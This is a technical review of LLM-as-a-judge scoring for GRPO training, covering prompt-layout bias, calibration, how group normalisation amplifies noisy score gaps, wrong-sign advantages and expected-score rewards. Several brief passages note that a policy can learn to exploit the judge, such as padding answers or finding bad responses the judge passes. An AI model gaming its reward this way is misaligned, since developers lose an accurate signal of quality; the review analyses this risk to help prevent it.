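Li, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, changed parts of the scoring prompt that should not affect scores. They had noticed that adding one example of a 4-point answer to a prompt shifted the scores of unrelated answers. Five judges scored about 5,400 responses from 1 to 5 at temperature 0, writing feedback before each score. The standard prompt described each score in order from 1 to 5 and included no reference answer.

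The table gives the share of scores that changed on BiGGen Bench, the largest of the four datasets. The number in brackets is the average change in points over all responses, including those whose score stayed the same.

| Change to the prompt | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3 | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-8B | Mistral-Small-24B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rubric listed from 5 to 1 | 23.6% (0.29) | 24.2% (0.29) | 28.6% (0.33) | 46.2% (0.53) | 31.0% (0.34) |
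| Rubric in random order | 22.6% (0.27) | 30.9% (0.36) | 26.1% (0.30) | 34.9% (0.40) | 28.0% (0.31) |
| Letters E to A as labels | 18.2% (0.21) | 19.9% (0.23) | 25.1% (0.28) | 30.5% (0.35) | 25.4% (0.27) |
| Roman numerals as labels | 16.5% (0.19) | 19.5% (0.23) | 28.9% (0.33) | 33.0% (0.38) | 21.8% (0.23) |
| Reference answer added, marked 5 | 45.5% (0.56) | 39.0% (0.49) | 37.6% (0.77) | 36.5% (0.44) | 35.4% (0.41) |

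Most changes in the first four rows were by a single point. Larger judges were usually steadier, but on MT-Bench, using Roman numerals changed 51.9% of Qwen3-32B's scores and 40.3% of Qwen3-8B's.

Li and colleagues did not rerun the unchanged prompt, so some of these scores might have changed anyway. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Subasic, Levert and colleagues, 2026) reports such reruns for five judge models, including GPT-4o. Over five identical runs at a temperature close to 0, 89.8% of judgements stayed the same. Variation between identical runs could explain a noticeable part of GPT-4o's 16.5%, but could hardly explain Qwen3-8B's 46.2%.

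The judges' accuracy changed much less than their scores did. Across the standard prompt and the four changes of order or label, GPT-4o's rank correlation with human ratings on BiGGen Bench stayed between 0.56 and 0.59, and Qwen3-8B's stayed between 0.48 and 0.52. Changing the layout seems mostly to affect which responses the judge gets wrong. The gains from unusual formats, such as a descending rubric or letter grades, are small and differ from judge to judge, so they only weakly support Li and colleagues' recommendation to try them.

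Reference answers are a separate case because they give the judge new information, so a changed score may be a corrected one. Li and colleagues found that a reference marked 5 gave the best or nearly the best agreement with human ratings. When the reference was marked anywhere from 1 to 4, DeepSeek-V3 and both Qwen3 judges tended to give scores close to that mark. But GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o had written a new answer to fit each of these lower marks, so the experiment doesn't show how much the number alone affected the judges' scores.

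### Rewording the whole prompt

Subasic and colleagues tested five judge models with the original prompt and four paraphrases of the whole prompt for each task. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was 0.89 when the same prompt ran five times near temperature 0. Across paraphrases it averaged 0.40 in their table, although their text gives 0.24. Even the higher figure is about the same as the 0.39 they measured with a fixed prompt at temperature 0.7. Ten people who scored answers under the same paraphrased instructions reached 0.80.

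Two features of the study may exaggerate the effect. People rated the paraphrases 76 out of 100 for setting the same task, so some may have set a slightly different one. Kappa also counts scores of 8 and 9 as disagreeing just as much as scores of 1 and 10. Agreement was only 0.28 on open-ended answers scored from 1 to 10, but in one test with the same type of judge, all five wordings ranked four models in the same order. If a wording lowers every score by one point, kappa falls sharply but GRPO's advantages stay the same.

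Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) compared responses to the same prompt in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, so their results are closer to what GRPO needs. They listed the five score descriptions in ten different orders, with each score appearing equally often in each position. An unbiased judge would choose each position 20% of the time. On news summaries, Gemma-3-27B chose the last position 31.4% of the time and the first 11.5%. GPT-OSS-20B chose the first position 27.8% of the time and the last 16.8%, while GPT-OSS-120B chose all positions almost equally often.

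They then ranked four responses per prompt in two ways, once with scores averaged over the ten orders and once with scores averaged over ten runs in the usual order. The two rankings put different responses first on 15% to 41% of prompts, depending on the judge and dataset. Some of these differences may only come from breaking ties, since ten runs in the usual order are nearly identical and often average to tied whole numbers, while averages over different orders seldom tie. Even so, the rubric's layout can change which response in a group scores highest.

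When one prompt asked for scores on several criteria, moving a criterion to another place in the list changed its average score by up to 0.80 points on a 5-point scale. Telling the judge to ignore the order of the score descriptions had almost no effect on its bias toward certain positions, but adding two worked reference points, one for each end of the scale, reduced the bias by about a third.

A prompt that suits one judge may not suit another. In *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026), the prompting strategy by itself explained 1.2% of the variance in scores, while the particular combination of judge and strategy explained 5.6%. The same is true of the numerical range, as *Same Judgement, Different Scores* showed.

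Judges can also miss changes that should alter their verdicts. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reversed the meaning of the criterion in 1,000 medical conversations and kept the response the same, so the verdict should have flipped every time. It flipped in 16.8% of cases with a Gemma judge and 32.2% with a LLaMA judge. Some of the reversed criteria may not have been true opposites, because a small model, Mistral-7B, wrote them, though the researchers checked them by hand. Still, the figures suggest that these judges often relied on a general impression of the response and paid little attention to the criterion.

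### What calibration means

A judge's scores are calibrated if they match an outside standard. For example, if the standard is human ratings, the responses that the judge scores 8 should have an average human rating of 8. Calibration is different from putting responses in the right order.

| Response | Human rating | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 7 | 5 |
| 2 | 4 | 8 | 5 |
| 3 | 6 | 9 | 5 |
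| 4 | 8 | 10 | 5 |

Judge A is badly calibrated, with scores 3.5 points too high on average, but it ranks the responses in the same order as the human ratings. Judge B gives every response a 5, which matches their average human rating, so it is calibrated, but its scores don't distinguish between the responses. Group normalisation turns judge A's scores into advantages of −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34, exactly what the human ratings would give. It turns all four of judge B's scores into advantages of 0.

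If a judge is well calibrated, about 80% of the verdicts it gives with 80% confidence are correct. The usual measure of calibration, expected calibration error, groups verdicts with similar confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by the number of verdicts in each group. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that a model can reach an error of zero by always stating its overall accuracy as its confidence, even though this gives right and wrong answers the same confidence.

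A model's forecasts about its own mathematics show the reverse. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), a model estimated its chances of settling each of 87 open conjectures. The estimates averaged 61.7%, but it settled only nine conjectures, or 10.3%. Its squared error was higher than if every estimate had been 50%. Yet when a conjecture it settled was compared with one it didn't, the settled one had the higher estimate 71.4% of the time, so the estimates were of some use for choosing which problems to try.

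### How well calibrated judges are

In *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Tian, Han and colleagues (2025) report the broadest measurement of judges' stated confidence. They tested 14 models on JudgeBench, 350 pairs of answers in which one is correct and the other subtly wrong. Each model chose an answer and stated its confidence. The calibration error was 11.8 percentage points for Qwen3-235B, 18.0 for Claude Sonnet 4, 26.4 for GPT-4.1 and 39.3 for GPT-4o, and most of the models were overconfident.

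The size of these errors is uncertain. GPT-4o's accuracy was 49.7% and Mistral-Nemo's was 20.3%, although guessing between two answers should give 50%. This suggests that the scoring was stricter than marking one choice per pair right or wrong, which would make the models look more overconfident than they were. The models are also well behind current ones, which may do better. But *ConfidenceBench* (2026), which tested 15 models on general questions rather than judging, found that newer models were not always better calibrated.

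Tian and colleagues also estimated confidence in two other ways, by counting how often ten sampled verdicts agreed and by reading the probability of the verdict's token. GPT-4o's calibration error was even higher with these methods, at 47.1 points for the first and 45.1 for the second. Its repeated verdicts agreed far more often than they were correct, so agreement between repeated calls is weak evidence that a judge is right.

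Token probabilities can also fail to separate right verdicts from wrong ones. The judges in *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) decided whether passages were relevant to a search query. In the yes/no version of the task, every judge averaged more than 95% confidence on both its right and its wrong verdicts, so a developer could not have used that confidence to discard the errors.

Judges can understate or exaggerate differences in quality, depending on the task. *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score* (2026) found that three judges of image-and-text answers scored poor answers too high and excellent ones too low. In *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* (2026), the judge and a human rater both preferred refined code to raw decompiler output, but the gap between the judge's scores was 2.8 times as large as the rater's. That comparison is based on one rater and 20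 pairs, and it doesn't show whether the judge or the rater was closer to the truth.

A developer with some human ratings can correct such errors without retraining the judge. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (2026) found that the ratio between human and judge scores was stable for most of its metrics, so a correction factor would be enough. *Quantiles, Not Points* (2026) matches the distribution of judge scores to that of human scores, so that a score at the judge's 70th percentile becomes the score at the human raters' 70th percentile.

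Calibration corrections do less for GRPO than for a published benchmark. GRPO normalises scores within each group, which already cancels a constant factor or offset. Matching percentiles can change the spacing between scores, and therefore the advantages, but it can't reorder two responses or separate a tie. Calibration matters more when training uses the score's absolute value, for example by adding it to another reward or keeping only responses above a fixed score.

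### Sorting the errors

The errors differ in whether another call would expose them and in what they do to a group.

| Source of error | Example | Does repeating the call reveal it? | Effect within a group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance in a single call | The judge notices a broken requirement on only some calls | Yes | Changes the order at random |
| Prompt, same effect on every response | A strict wording lowers all scores by one point | No | Cancels |
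| Prompt, different effect on different responses | The judge favours the last score listed when it is unsure | No | Can change the order in the same way at every step |
| Feature of the response | Padding raises the score | No | Rewards the feature |

Averaging repeated calls reduces only random error. According to *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026), averaging over several wordings also reduces the error from any one wording. Both methods keep the same judge model, so the error from the choice of model remains unless another model is added. That error can be large. Yagubyan's two judges came from the same company, yet their majority verdicts agreed on only 22 of 29 questions.

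Xu and colleagues' results fit this account. Using ten different rubric orders improved agreement with human ratings. Three different orders achieved 70% of that improvement, while running one order ten times at temperature 0 achieved only 8%. The comparison is somewhat unfair to repetition, because repeated calls at temperature 0 return nearly the same score.

*Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) describes how to identify a judge's main problem before collecting any human ratings. The method estimates how much the judge's assessments vary between versions of the prompt, and what share of the variation in its scores reflects real differences in quality. If assessments vary too much between prompts but that share is high, the wording is probably the main problem. If the share is low, the judge model itself is too unreliable, and a better prompt is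 unlikely to fix it. A judge can do well on both measures and still make systematic errors, such as overrating padded answers.

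## How group normalisation enlarges small and noisy differences

A judge that wavers between 7 and 8 can do harm in GRPO because a one-point difference often produces a large update. GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which removes the overall size of the score differences from the calculation.

### The same advantages from any gap

Let d_i be the difference between the reward of response i and the group's mean reward. The group's variance is the average squared difference, s² = (d_1² + … + d_G²) / G, and the advantage is A_i = d_i / s. The average squared advantage is therefore

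(A_1² + … + A_G²) / G = (d_1² + … + d_G²) / (G s²) = 1

So the root mean square of the advantages, a measure of their typical size that ignores signs, is 1 in every group that is not fully tied, whatever the actual scores are. Three groups of eight show the effect.

| Scores | Standard deviation | Advantages |
|---|---|---|
| 5, 7 (six times), 9 | 1 | −2, 0 (six times), +2 |
| 7, 8 (six times), 9 | 0.5 | −2, 0 (six times), +2 |
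| 7.99, 8.00 (six times), 8.01 | 0.005 | −2, 0 (six times), +2 |

A difference of a hundredth of a point in quality affects the policy update as much as a two-point difference, though a reader might well notice the larger difference and could not notice the smaller one. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Many Right Answers, One Training Example*, prove the equivalent result for software that uses the sample standard deviation, where the squared advantages add up to G − 1 instead of G.

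Most software adds a small constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero. *Faithful Mobile GUI Agents with Guided Advantage Estimator* (2026) points out that this constant dominates when the spread is very small, so the advantages shrink towards zero. Li and colleagues use a constant of 0.0001, which halves the advantages only when the standard deviation is also 0.0001. In the third group above, it reduces them from 2 to 1.96. When a judge gives whole-number scores, any group whose scores are not all equal has a standard deviation far above 0.0001, so the constant does not stop normalisation from enlarging small differences.

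*Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) explains that dividing by the standard deviation reduces the influence of prompts with widely spread rewards, which lowers the variance of the updates and makes training more stable. The division is nearly harmless for the pass/fail rewards of a rule-based checker. Li and colleagues show that the sample standard deviation of eight such rewards lies between 0.354 and 0.535 unless they all tie, so the division can change one group's weight relative to another's by a factor of at most 1.51. For whole-number scores from 1 to 10, the range is 0.354 (one response a point above seven equal ones) to 4.81 (four 1s and four 10s), a factor of almost 14. With decimal scores, only the constant added to the standard deviation limits the factor.

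### Tied and nearly tied groups

When all eight scores are equal, the formula gives 0/0. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (Vojnovic and Yun, 2025) defines the advantage as zero here, and software that adds a constant to the denominator also gets zero. The scores then contribute nothing to the update.

The KL penalty still contributes to the gradient, however. In *RAGEN-2*, Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026) trained language model agents and sorted their prompts into six equal-sized sets by reward variance. The gradient from the rewards was smaller in the low-variance sets, while the gradient from the KL penalty and a bonus for varied output was about the same in all six. Where rewards barely differ, the policy therefore moves mainly in response to terms that don't depend on how good its responses are.

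Suppose one response scores δ more than the other seven, which are tied. The lone response is then 7δ/8 above the group's mean, and the others are δ/8 below it. The population standard deviation is √7 δ/8. Dividing by it gives the lone response an advantage of √7, or about 2.65, and each of the others −0.38. With the sample standard deviation, the advantages are 2.47 and −0.35. In both cases δ cancels, so a one-point gap produces the same advantages as a nine-point gap.

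An advantage of 2.65 is also the highest that any response in a group of eight can receive, whatever the scores. The smallest possible break in a tie thus takes the group from no reward-driven update to one that contains the largest possible advantage. (The same arithmetic favours a rare exploit on a prompt where every other response fails, which matters for how policies learn to exploit the judge.)

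Chance can easily break a tie. Suppose eight responses are equally good, and the judge gives each an 8 with probability 90% and a 9 with probability 10%. All eight get the same score in 43% of groups. In another 38%, exactly one response gets a 9, and the update favours that response as strongly as the formula allows.

Li and colleagues ran into a version of this problem while training models to recommend films in reply to requests on Reddit. One possible reward for a title was the share of human repliers who had suggested it. If only one of the eight sampled lists had a title that anyone had suggested, that title got the same advantage whether one of 40 repliers had named it or all 40 had. A run with this reward on Llama-3.2-3B diverged, and its KL divergence from the reference model rose from 0.6 to 47 after about 850 steps. But the run also lacked a control on the length of the lists.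 Another model trained normally on the same reward with that control, and Li and colleagues describe the amplification as a worst case rather than a typical outcome.

Rewards with several parts have a similar weakness. Suppose all eight responses fail and get a main reward of 0, but a small bonus adds 0.01 to one of them. That response gets an advantage of 2.65, although the developer meant the bonus to be minor. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) tested such rewards on agents that seldom succeed at long tasks. A small extra term supplied most of the variation within groups, and training collapsed. Subtracting the group's mean without dividing by the standard deviation made the effect harmless, which is good evidence that the division caused the damage.

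Partly tied groups can still produce full-sized updates, so the number of tied pairs doesn't show how often the scores produce no update. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* reports both the share of response pairs with equal rewards and the share of groups in which all rewards are equal. The first measures how many distinctions the judge failed to make, and the second measures how often the scores produce no update. In the paper's example, a group has six rewards of 0.8, one of 0.6 and one of 0. Fifteen of the 28 pairs tie, or 53.6%, but the group is not fully tied. The advantages are +0.47 for each of the six, −0.28 for the response with 0.6 and −2.56 for the response with 0.

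### Groups of two

When a group has only two responses, each score is half the gap between them away from the mean, and the standard deviation is also half the gap. The advantages are therefore +1 and −1, whether the judge gave 8 and 7 or 10 and 1. Vojnovic and Yun conclude that a group of two turns pointwise scores into a pairwise preference, because the update depends on which response scored higher, not by how much. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) reaches the same result.

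The loss of scale affects both the final policy and how fast training reaches it. Suppose the reference model gives two answers equally often, and the judge always scores one of them 0.01 higher on a scale from 0 to 1. In standard reinforcement learning from human feedback, which does not divide by a standard deviation, the KL penalty stops such a small difference from moving the policy far. With a penalty weight of 0.04, the policy ends up giving the higher-scoring answer about 56% of the time. Under Vojnovic and Yun's analysis of GRPO with groups of two, the same penalty weight leads to about 98%, whether the gap is 0.01 or 0.5.

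Noise weakens this effect but does not remove it. If the judge scored that answer higher in 55% of comparisons and lower in the other 45%, the same calculation shows that the settled policy would give that answer about 84% of the time. A slight but consistent preference in a noisy judge can therefore become a strong preference in the policy. These results assume an idealised policy that trains until it stops changing, and real runs usually end earlier.

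### When part of the spread is noise

Suppose each reward is the response's true quality plus a random judge error unrelated to quality. Within a group, true quality has standard deviation t and the judge's error has standard deviation n. The two variances add, so GRPO divides by a standard deviation of about √(t² + n²).

The covariance between reward and true quality is t², because the error is unrelated to quality and contributes nothing. A correlation is the covariance divided by both standard deviations, which gives

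correlation of advantage with true quality ≈ t² / (t √(t² + n²)) = t / √(t² + n²)

If n is 1 point, the correlation is 0.45 when t is 0.5 points and 0.10 when t is 0.1 points. The advantages have a root mean square of 1 in both cases, so the second group affects the policy as strongly as the first while carrying much less information. The formula describes an average over many groups, and the correlation in any one group of eight may be much higher or lower.

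*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) uses the same model of true utility plus noise. It concludes that normalisation helps when rewards are reliable but harms when they are noisy and close together, and supports this with runs that leave out the standard deviation. Researchers who train image generators call the enlarged differences an "illusory advantage".

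Yagubyan's measurements, described earlier, suggest realistic sizes for t and n. Repeated scores had a standard deviation of about 0.60 points, which is an estimate of n. The average gaps between two good responses were 0.36 and 0.19 points, which imply t values of about 0.32 and 0.17 if quality follows a normal distribution. Noise would then account for about 78% and 93% of the squared advantages. Yagubyan attributes only 44.7% of the variance in scores across all questions to noise, but that variance includes differences between questions, which GRPO subtracts. The 78% and 93% figures are only a rough guide because the pairs of responses were not groups from a policy in training.

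A developer can estimate t without human ratings by scoring the responses in some groups several times. The variance between repeated scores of one response estimates n². Subtracting it from the variance of single scores within a group gives an estimate of t². For example, if single scores within a group have a variance of 1.25 and repeated scores of one response have a variance of 1, the estimate of t² is 0.25 and that of t is 0.5. However, this method treats every consistent difference in scores as a difference in quality, even if it comes from the judge's preference for padding.

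Wang and colleagues prove that the random error in a prompt's normalised update has a lower limit proportional to n² divided by the variance of the rewards. They describe this as noise growing as reward variance falls. The growth is bounded, because the reward variance includes the noise and the ratio is therefore n² / (t² + n²), which can never exceed 1. As the responses become more alike, noise takes up a larger share of an update whose size stays fixed.

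A similar problem affects their upper limit on the signal-to-noise ratio, which is √G times the standard deviation of the rewards divided by n. If all responses are equally good, the scores differ only because of noise and the true ratio is zero, but the limit is still √G, or 2.8 for eight responses. The spread of a group's scores alone therefore cannot show whether the responses differ in quality.

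### Why similar responses make the problem worse

Training tends to make a policy more deterministic, so its eight responses to a prompt become more alike and t falls, but the judge's error does not. If n stays at 1 while t falls from 0.5 to 0.1, the share of the squared advantages that reflects quality falls from 20% to 1%.

With a reliable checker, a policy that always succeeds or always fails on a prompt receives equal rewards across the group, so the group wastes computation but does not change the policy. *Faithful Mobile GUI Agents with Guided Advantage Estimator* observed this in agents that operate phone apps, where groups with equal or nearly equal rewards persisted throughout training and tended to become more common. If a noisy judge scored the same groups, many would still contain a score that was off by a point, and the updates would continue at full size with little left to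 learn.

Whole-number scores give some protection against this. If eight responses deserve about 8.1 and the judge's errors are around a tenth of a point, every score rounds to 8 and the group ties. Decimal scores would almost never all tie, so normalisation would turn the same tiny errors into full-sized advantages. Rounding does not help against errors of a whole point.

### How often the sign is wrong

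The most damaging error is an advantage with the wrong sign, which makes a better-than-average response less likely or a worse-than-average one more likely. *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) derives how often this happens when the judge's errors are independent and normally distributed.

GRPO compares a response's score with the group's mean, and the mean contains errors too. If e_j is the error in the score of response j, the error that remains after subtracting the mean is

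(1 − 1/G) e_j − (1/G) × (the sum of the other G − 1 errors)

The error that remains after subtracting the group mean has variance n² [(1 − 1/G)² + (G − 1)/G²], which simplifies to n² (1 − 1/G). Subtracting the mean removes a little of the noise because each response's own error is part of the mean. For eight responses, the standard deviation of the remaining error is 0.935n.

Consider a response whose true quality is one standard deviation, t, above the group's mean. Its advantage has the wrong sign if the remaining error is below −t. With Φ(x) for the probability that a standard normal variable is below x, this gives

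probability of a wrong sign = Φ( −t / (n √(1 − 1/G)) )

For t = 0.5, n = 1 and G = 8, the value inside the brackets is −0.53 and the probability is about 30%. The table covers other values of t with the same n and G.

| Spread of true quality (t) | Share of squared advantages due to noise | Correlation with true quality | Wrong sign, one standard deviation from the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 0.89 | 2% |
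| 1 | 50% | 0.71 | 14% |
| 0.5 | 80% | 0.45 | 30% |
| 0.25 | 94% | 0.24 | 39% |
| 0.1 | 99% | 0.10 | 46% |

An error of about one point is realistic for at least one task. Zheng and colleagues had three LLM judges score travel plans for groups of people from 1 to 10 at temperature 0. They rewrote each plan in 55 ways that kept its content, such as changing the order in which it discussed the travellers. For medium- and high-quality plans for eight people, the scores of these rewrites had a variance of 1.10, or a standard deviation of 1.05 points. Scoring an unchanged plan again gave a variance of 0.42. One of the judges, Gemini-3-Flash, always gave identical inputs the same score, but reordering the travellers in one plan raised its score from 3.5 to 5.5. As noted earlier, such errors can act as noise in training even when repeating a call reveals none.

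Zheng and colleagues call their formula optimistic, and their best reason is that most responses lie less than one standard deviation from the mean, where signs flip more easily. If quality is also normally distributed, about 35% of signs are wrong on average across all responses for t = 0.5, compared with 30% for the response in the formula. They also note that the formula leaves out the systematic biases of real judges. Their remaining reason is that errors for the same prompt are correlated, but this seems to make the formula pessimistic. If the judge is too harsh on a whole group, subtracting the mean removes the shared part of the error and leaves less noise than the formula assumes.

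### Which errors cancel

Group normalisation cancels a shift or stretch that applies to every score in the group. Any other error can change the advantages, including those of responses that the judge scored correctly. The next table starts from correct scores of 7, 8 (six times) and 9, and shows what happens when the judge makes one kind of mistake. In two of the rows, the mistake affects the response called "the sixth 8".

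| What the judge does | The 7 | The first five 8s | The sixth 8 | The 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores correctly | −2 | 0 | 0 | +2 |
| Takes a point off every score | −2 | 0 | 0 | +2 |
| Shrinks every gap to 40%, keeping decimals | −2 | 0 | 0 | +2 |
| Never goes above 8 | −2.65 | +0.38 | +0.38 | +0.38 |
| Adds a point to the sixth 8 for padding | −1.88 | −0.21 | +1.46 | +1.46 |
| Returns an unreadable reply for the sixth 8, which counts as 0 | 0 | +0.37 | −2.60 | +0.74 |

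In the last row, a formatting failure in one judge call removes the penalty from the worst response and cuts the best response's advantage by more than half. In the padding row, the undeserved point raises the group's mean, so five responses that the judge scored correctly now receive slightly negative advantages.

A bias can also stop affecting the advantages once every response in the group has the feature that triggers it. If all eight responses contain the same amount of padding, each gains the same undeserved point and the advantages are correct again. But by then the policy has already learned to pad, and the judge's scores won't train it to stop unless it happens to produce an unpadded response that the judge rates more highly.

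Identical judge scores also cancel out when they are added to another reward or multiplied by it. *Correct Is Not Enough* (2026) trains models to write plans that a second model carries out, and rewards both successful execution and good reasoning. It shows that if a judge gives every plan in a group the same reasoning score, the combined reward ranks the plans exactly as execution alone would. The policy then learns nothing about reasoning from the judge's score, even if that score is high, low or accurate on average.

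### What limits the harm

A wrong sign on 30% of responses need not ruin training, because the other 70% push in the right direction. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) analysed this for a pass/fail grader in *Rate or Fate?*. They define J as the share of good responses that the grader passes minus the share of bad responses that it passes. The expected difference in advantage between a good and a bad response is J/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the pass/fail rewards.

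Suppose that half of a policy's responses are good, and a grader passes 80% of the good ones and 30% of the bad ones. J is 0.5, σ is about 0.5, and the expected difference is about 1. A perfect grader would give a difference of 2, so the errors halve the signal. The theory predicts that the policy eventually reaches the same accuracy as with a perfect grader if J is positive, and that training makes the policy worse if J is negative. Rad and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-3B to write Python code with artificially corrupted rewards. As predicted, accuracy rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative.

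The delay can still be long. According to their analysis, the share of bad responses late in a run is inversely proportional to the square of training time with a perfect grader, but only to training time itself with a grader that sometimes fails good responses. Cutting that share to a tenth therefore takes about three times the total training time with the perfect grader and ten times with the noisy one. A developer with a fixed budget may end up with a worse policy even though noise does not change the eventual result.

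The film recommender experiments show the same pattern. The standard method rewarded each list according to the suggestions of one randomly chosen person, and that choice accounted for 85% of the variance of the advantages. Training still raised the share of people's suggestions that appeared in the model's top 20 from 15.4% to 21.0% for a 2-billion-parameter model. When Li and colleagues rewarded lists against everyone's suggestions at once, the model reached the standard method's 2,000-step validation score in about half as many steps. Once neither method was still improving, their test scores differed by only 0.14 points, well within chance. The new method also changed how often each request appeared in training, so less noise may not explain the whole speed-up. The standard method's noise was also unbiased because the person was chosen at random, whereas an LLM judge's noise may be biased.

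Random errors also partly cancel when an update averages over many prompts. If the errors are independent, averaging over 64 prompts reduces their standard deviation to an eighth. Errors also partly cancel across successive updates. Wang and colleagues show that updates made of pure noise move the parameters like a random walk, in which the squared distance from the start grows in proportion to the number of steps. With a hundred times as many steps, noise typically moves the parameters ten times as far, while a steady signal moves them a hundred times as far.

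This helps most with lessons that recur across prompts, such as answering the question before giving background. It helps much less with a fact that matters for only one prompt, because the policy may see that prompt only a few times in training.

GRPO's cap on advantages limits the damage from any single score. If the judge gives seven responses an 8 and mistakenly gives another a 1, the last response's advantage is −2.65 after normalisation, compared with −6.1 if GRPO only subtracted the mean. Clipping also helps by limiting step size when training takes several updates from each batch, although, as explained earlier, it cannot correct an advantage with the wrong sign.

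Less noise does not guarantee a better policy, either. Zheng and colleagues trained the same travel planner with several judge-based rewards. For plans with eight travellers, scoring on fixed dimensions gave about half as much variance between rewrites as a single overall score (0.82 compared with 1.57). Yet on the benchmark's measure of how well plans served the group, the planner trained on the overall score did slightly better, scoring 6.50 compared with 6.31 for fixed dimensions and 6.17 for the untrained planner. The fixed dimensions may have removed useful differences between plans along with the noise, or measured something less relevant to the travellers.

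All of these limits hold only if the judge's errors do not consistently favour worse responses. Rad and colleagues note that a grader's error rates can change as the policy changes. If the policy finds a kind of bad response that the judge passes more often than good ones, J becomes negative for those prompts, and averaging over more of them pushes the policy more consistently in the wrong direction.

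## Averaging over token probabilities and repeated judgements

A single rating is one draw from the judge's score distribution, the probabilities that it assigns to each possible score. The luck of that draw supplies part of the noise that group normalisation enlarges. A common remedy is to replace the rating with the expected score, which is the mean of the distribution:

expected score = Σ s × p(s)

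Here s is a score on the scale, and p(s) is the probability that the judge gives that score. A developer can calculate the expected score from a single call by reading the probabilities of the score tokens, or can ask the judge for several ratings and average them.

Suppose the judge has these distributions for two responses to the same prompt.

| Response | 7 | 8 | 9 | Most likely score | Expected score |
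|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25% | 60% | 15% | 8 | 7.90 |
| B | 10% | 55% | 35% | 8 | 8.25 |

At temperature 0, the judge gives both responses an 8. At temperature 1, if the judge rated each response once, B would score higher 43% of the time, the two would tie 41% of the time, and A would score higher 16% of the time. Comparing expected scores always puts B ahead, by 0.35 points.

If the judge answers without reasoning, the average of many ratings sampled at temperature 1 approaches the expected score, which can be computed from the token probabilities in one call. Using the probabilities therefore removes the sampling noise with almost no extra computation. It does not remove errors caused by the prompt's wording or the judge's preferences, because those errors affect the probabilities themselves.

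### Reading the probabilities in practice

The formula is simplest when every score is a single token. Some models write 10 as two tokens, a 1 and a 0. If such a judge puts 60% on a score of 10 and 40% on a 9, the expected score is 9.6. A program that reads only the first token would treat the 10 as a 1 and return 4.2, so an excellent response would get a low reward.

Choosing a different scale avoids this. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) mostly uses scores from 1 to 9. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses 20 levels labelled with letters.

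The judge may also put some probability on tokens that are not scores, such as the first word of a sentence. *JudgeMoE* (Liu, James and colleagues, 2026) divides each score's probability by the total for all permitted scores, so that the probabilities add up to 1. *UniWorld-V2* (2025), which trains image-editing models on expected scores from 0 to 5, gives a formula without this step. Under that formula, a response gets 4.5 instead of 5 if the judge puts 90% of the probability on 5 and 10% on tokens that are not scores. Two equally good responses could then receive different rewards because the judge was more likely to start its assessment of one with a word instead of a score.

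When the judge writes an explanation first, the program must also find the score within the reply. Wang and colleagues look for a fixed phrase if the prompt asks for one. Otherwise they use the last token position where the permitted scores together have more than half of the probability. If there is no such position, they give the response the minimum score of 1. That default is safe enough in a benchmark, but in training it would distort the advantages of the whole group, like the unreadable reply described earlier.

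The remaining obstacle is access to the probabilities. For Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, Kwok and colleagues could read the probabilities of at most the 20 most likely tokens at each position. Some services provide no probabilities. Kwok and colleagues describe a two-stage workaround for those models, and developers can always use repeated ratings instead. Developers who run an open model as the judge on their own hardware can read every probability.

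### What the mean adds to the most likely score

Wang and colleagues tested whether the mean score picks better responses than the most likely score. They used four judges available in 2024: GPT-4o and three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Each test item was a prompt with two responses, one of which people had preferred. A correct choice earned one point and a tie earned half a point.

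The mean did better in 92 of 120 cases, where a case is one combination of judge, question format, prompt (with or without an explanation before the verdict) and set of test items. The cases are not independent, because many share a judge or a set of items, but the advantage was large for pointwise scores. The next table gives the results on RewardBench, a collection of 2,985 pairs, for judges that scored from 1 to 9 without first writing an explanation.

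| | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with the most likely score | 84.0% | 72.2% |
| Accuracy with the mean | 88.0% | 79.3% |
| Pairs that the most likely score tied | 17% | 35% |
| The mean's accuracy on those tied pairs | 72% | 69% |

Breaking ties accounts for nearly all of the improvement. On GPT-4o's tied pairs, accuracy was 50% by default with the most likely score and 72% with the mean. These ties made up 17% of the pairs, so the 22-point gain on them raises overall accuracy by about 3.7 points, out of a total gain of 4.0. The same calculation for Llama gives 6.7 of 7.1 points. Where the most likely scores differed, the two methods were about equally accurate.

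Widening the scale did not prevent ties as well as taking the mean did. When the judges scored from 1 to 99, GPT-4o's most likely scores tied slightly more often (20% of pairs), and Llama's still tied 24% of the time. The means on this scale, rounded to whole numbers, tied only 3% of the time for GPT-4o and 7% for Llama. The frequent ties between the most likely scores fit the clustering described earlier, but the probabilities of the less likely scores still carry information about which response the judge prefers.

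Wang and colleagues also tried a cautious version of the mean, which subtracts a measure of how far the distribution extends below it. A response to which the judge assigns some probability of being bad then scores lower than one with the same mean and less uncertainty. Accuracy rose only slightly, to 88.4% for GPT-4o and 79.9% for Llama.

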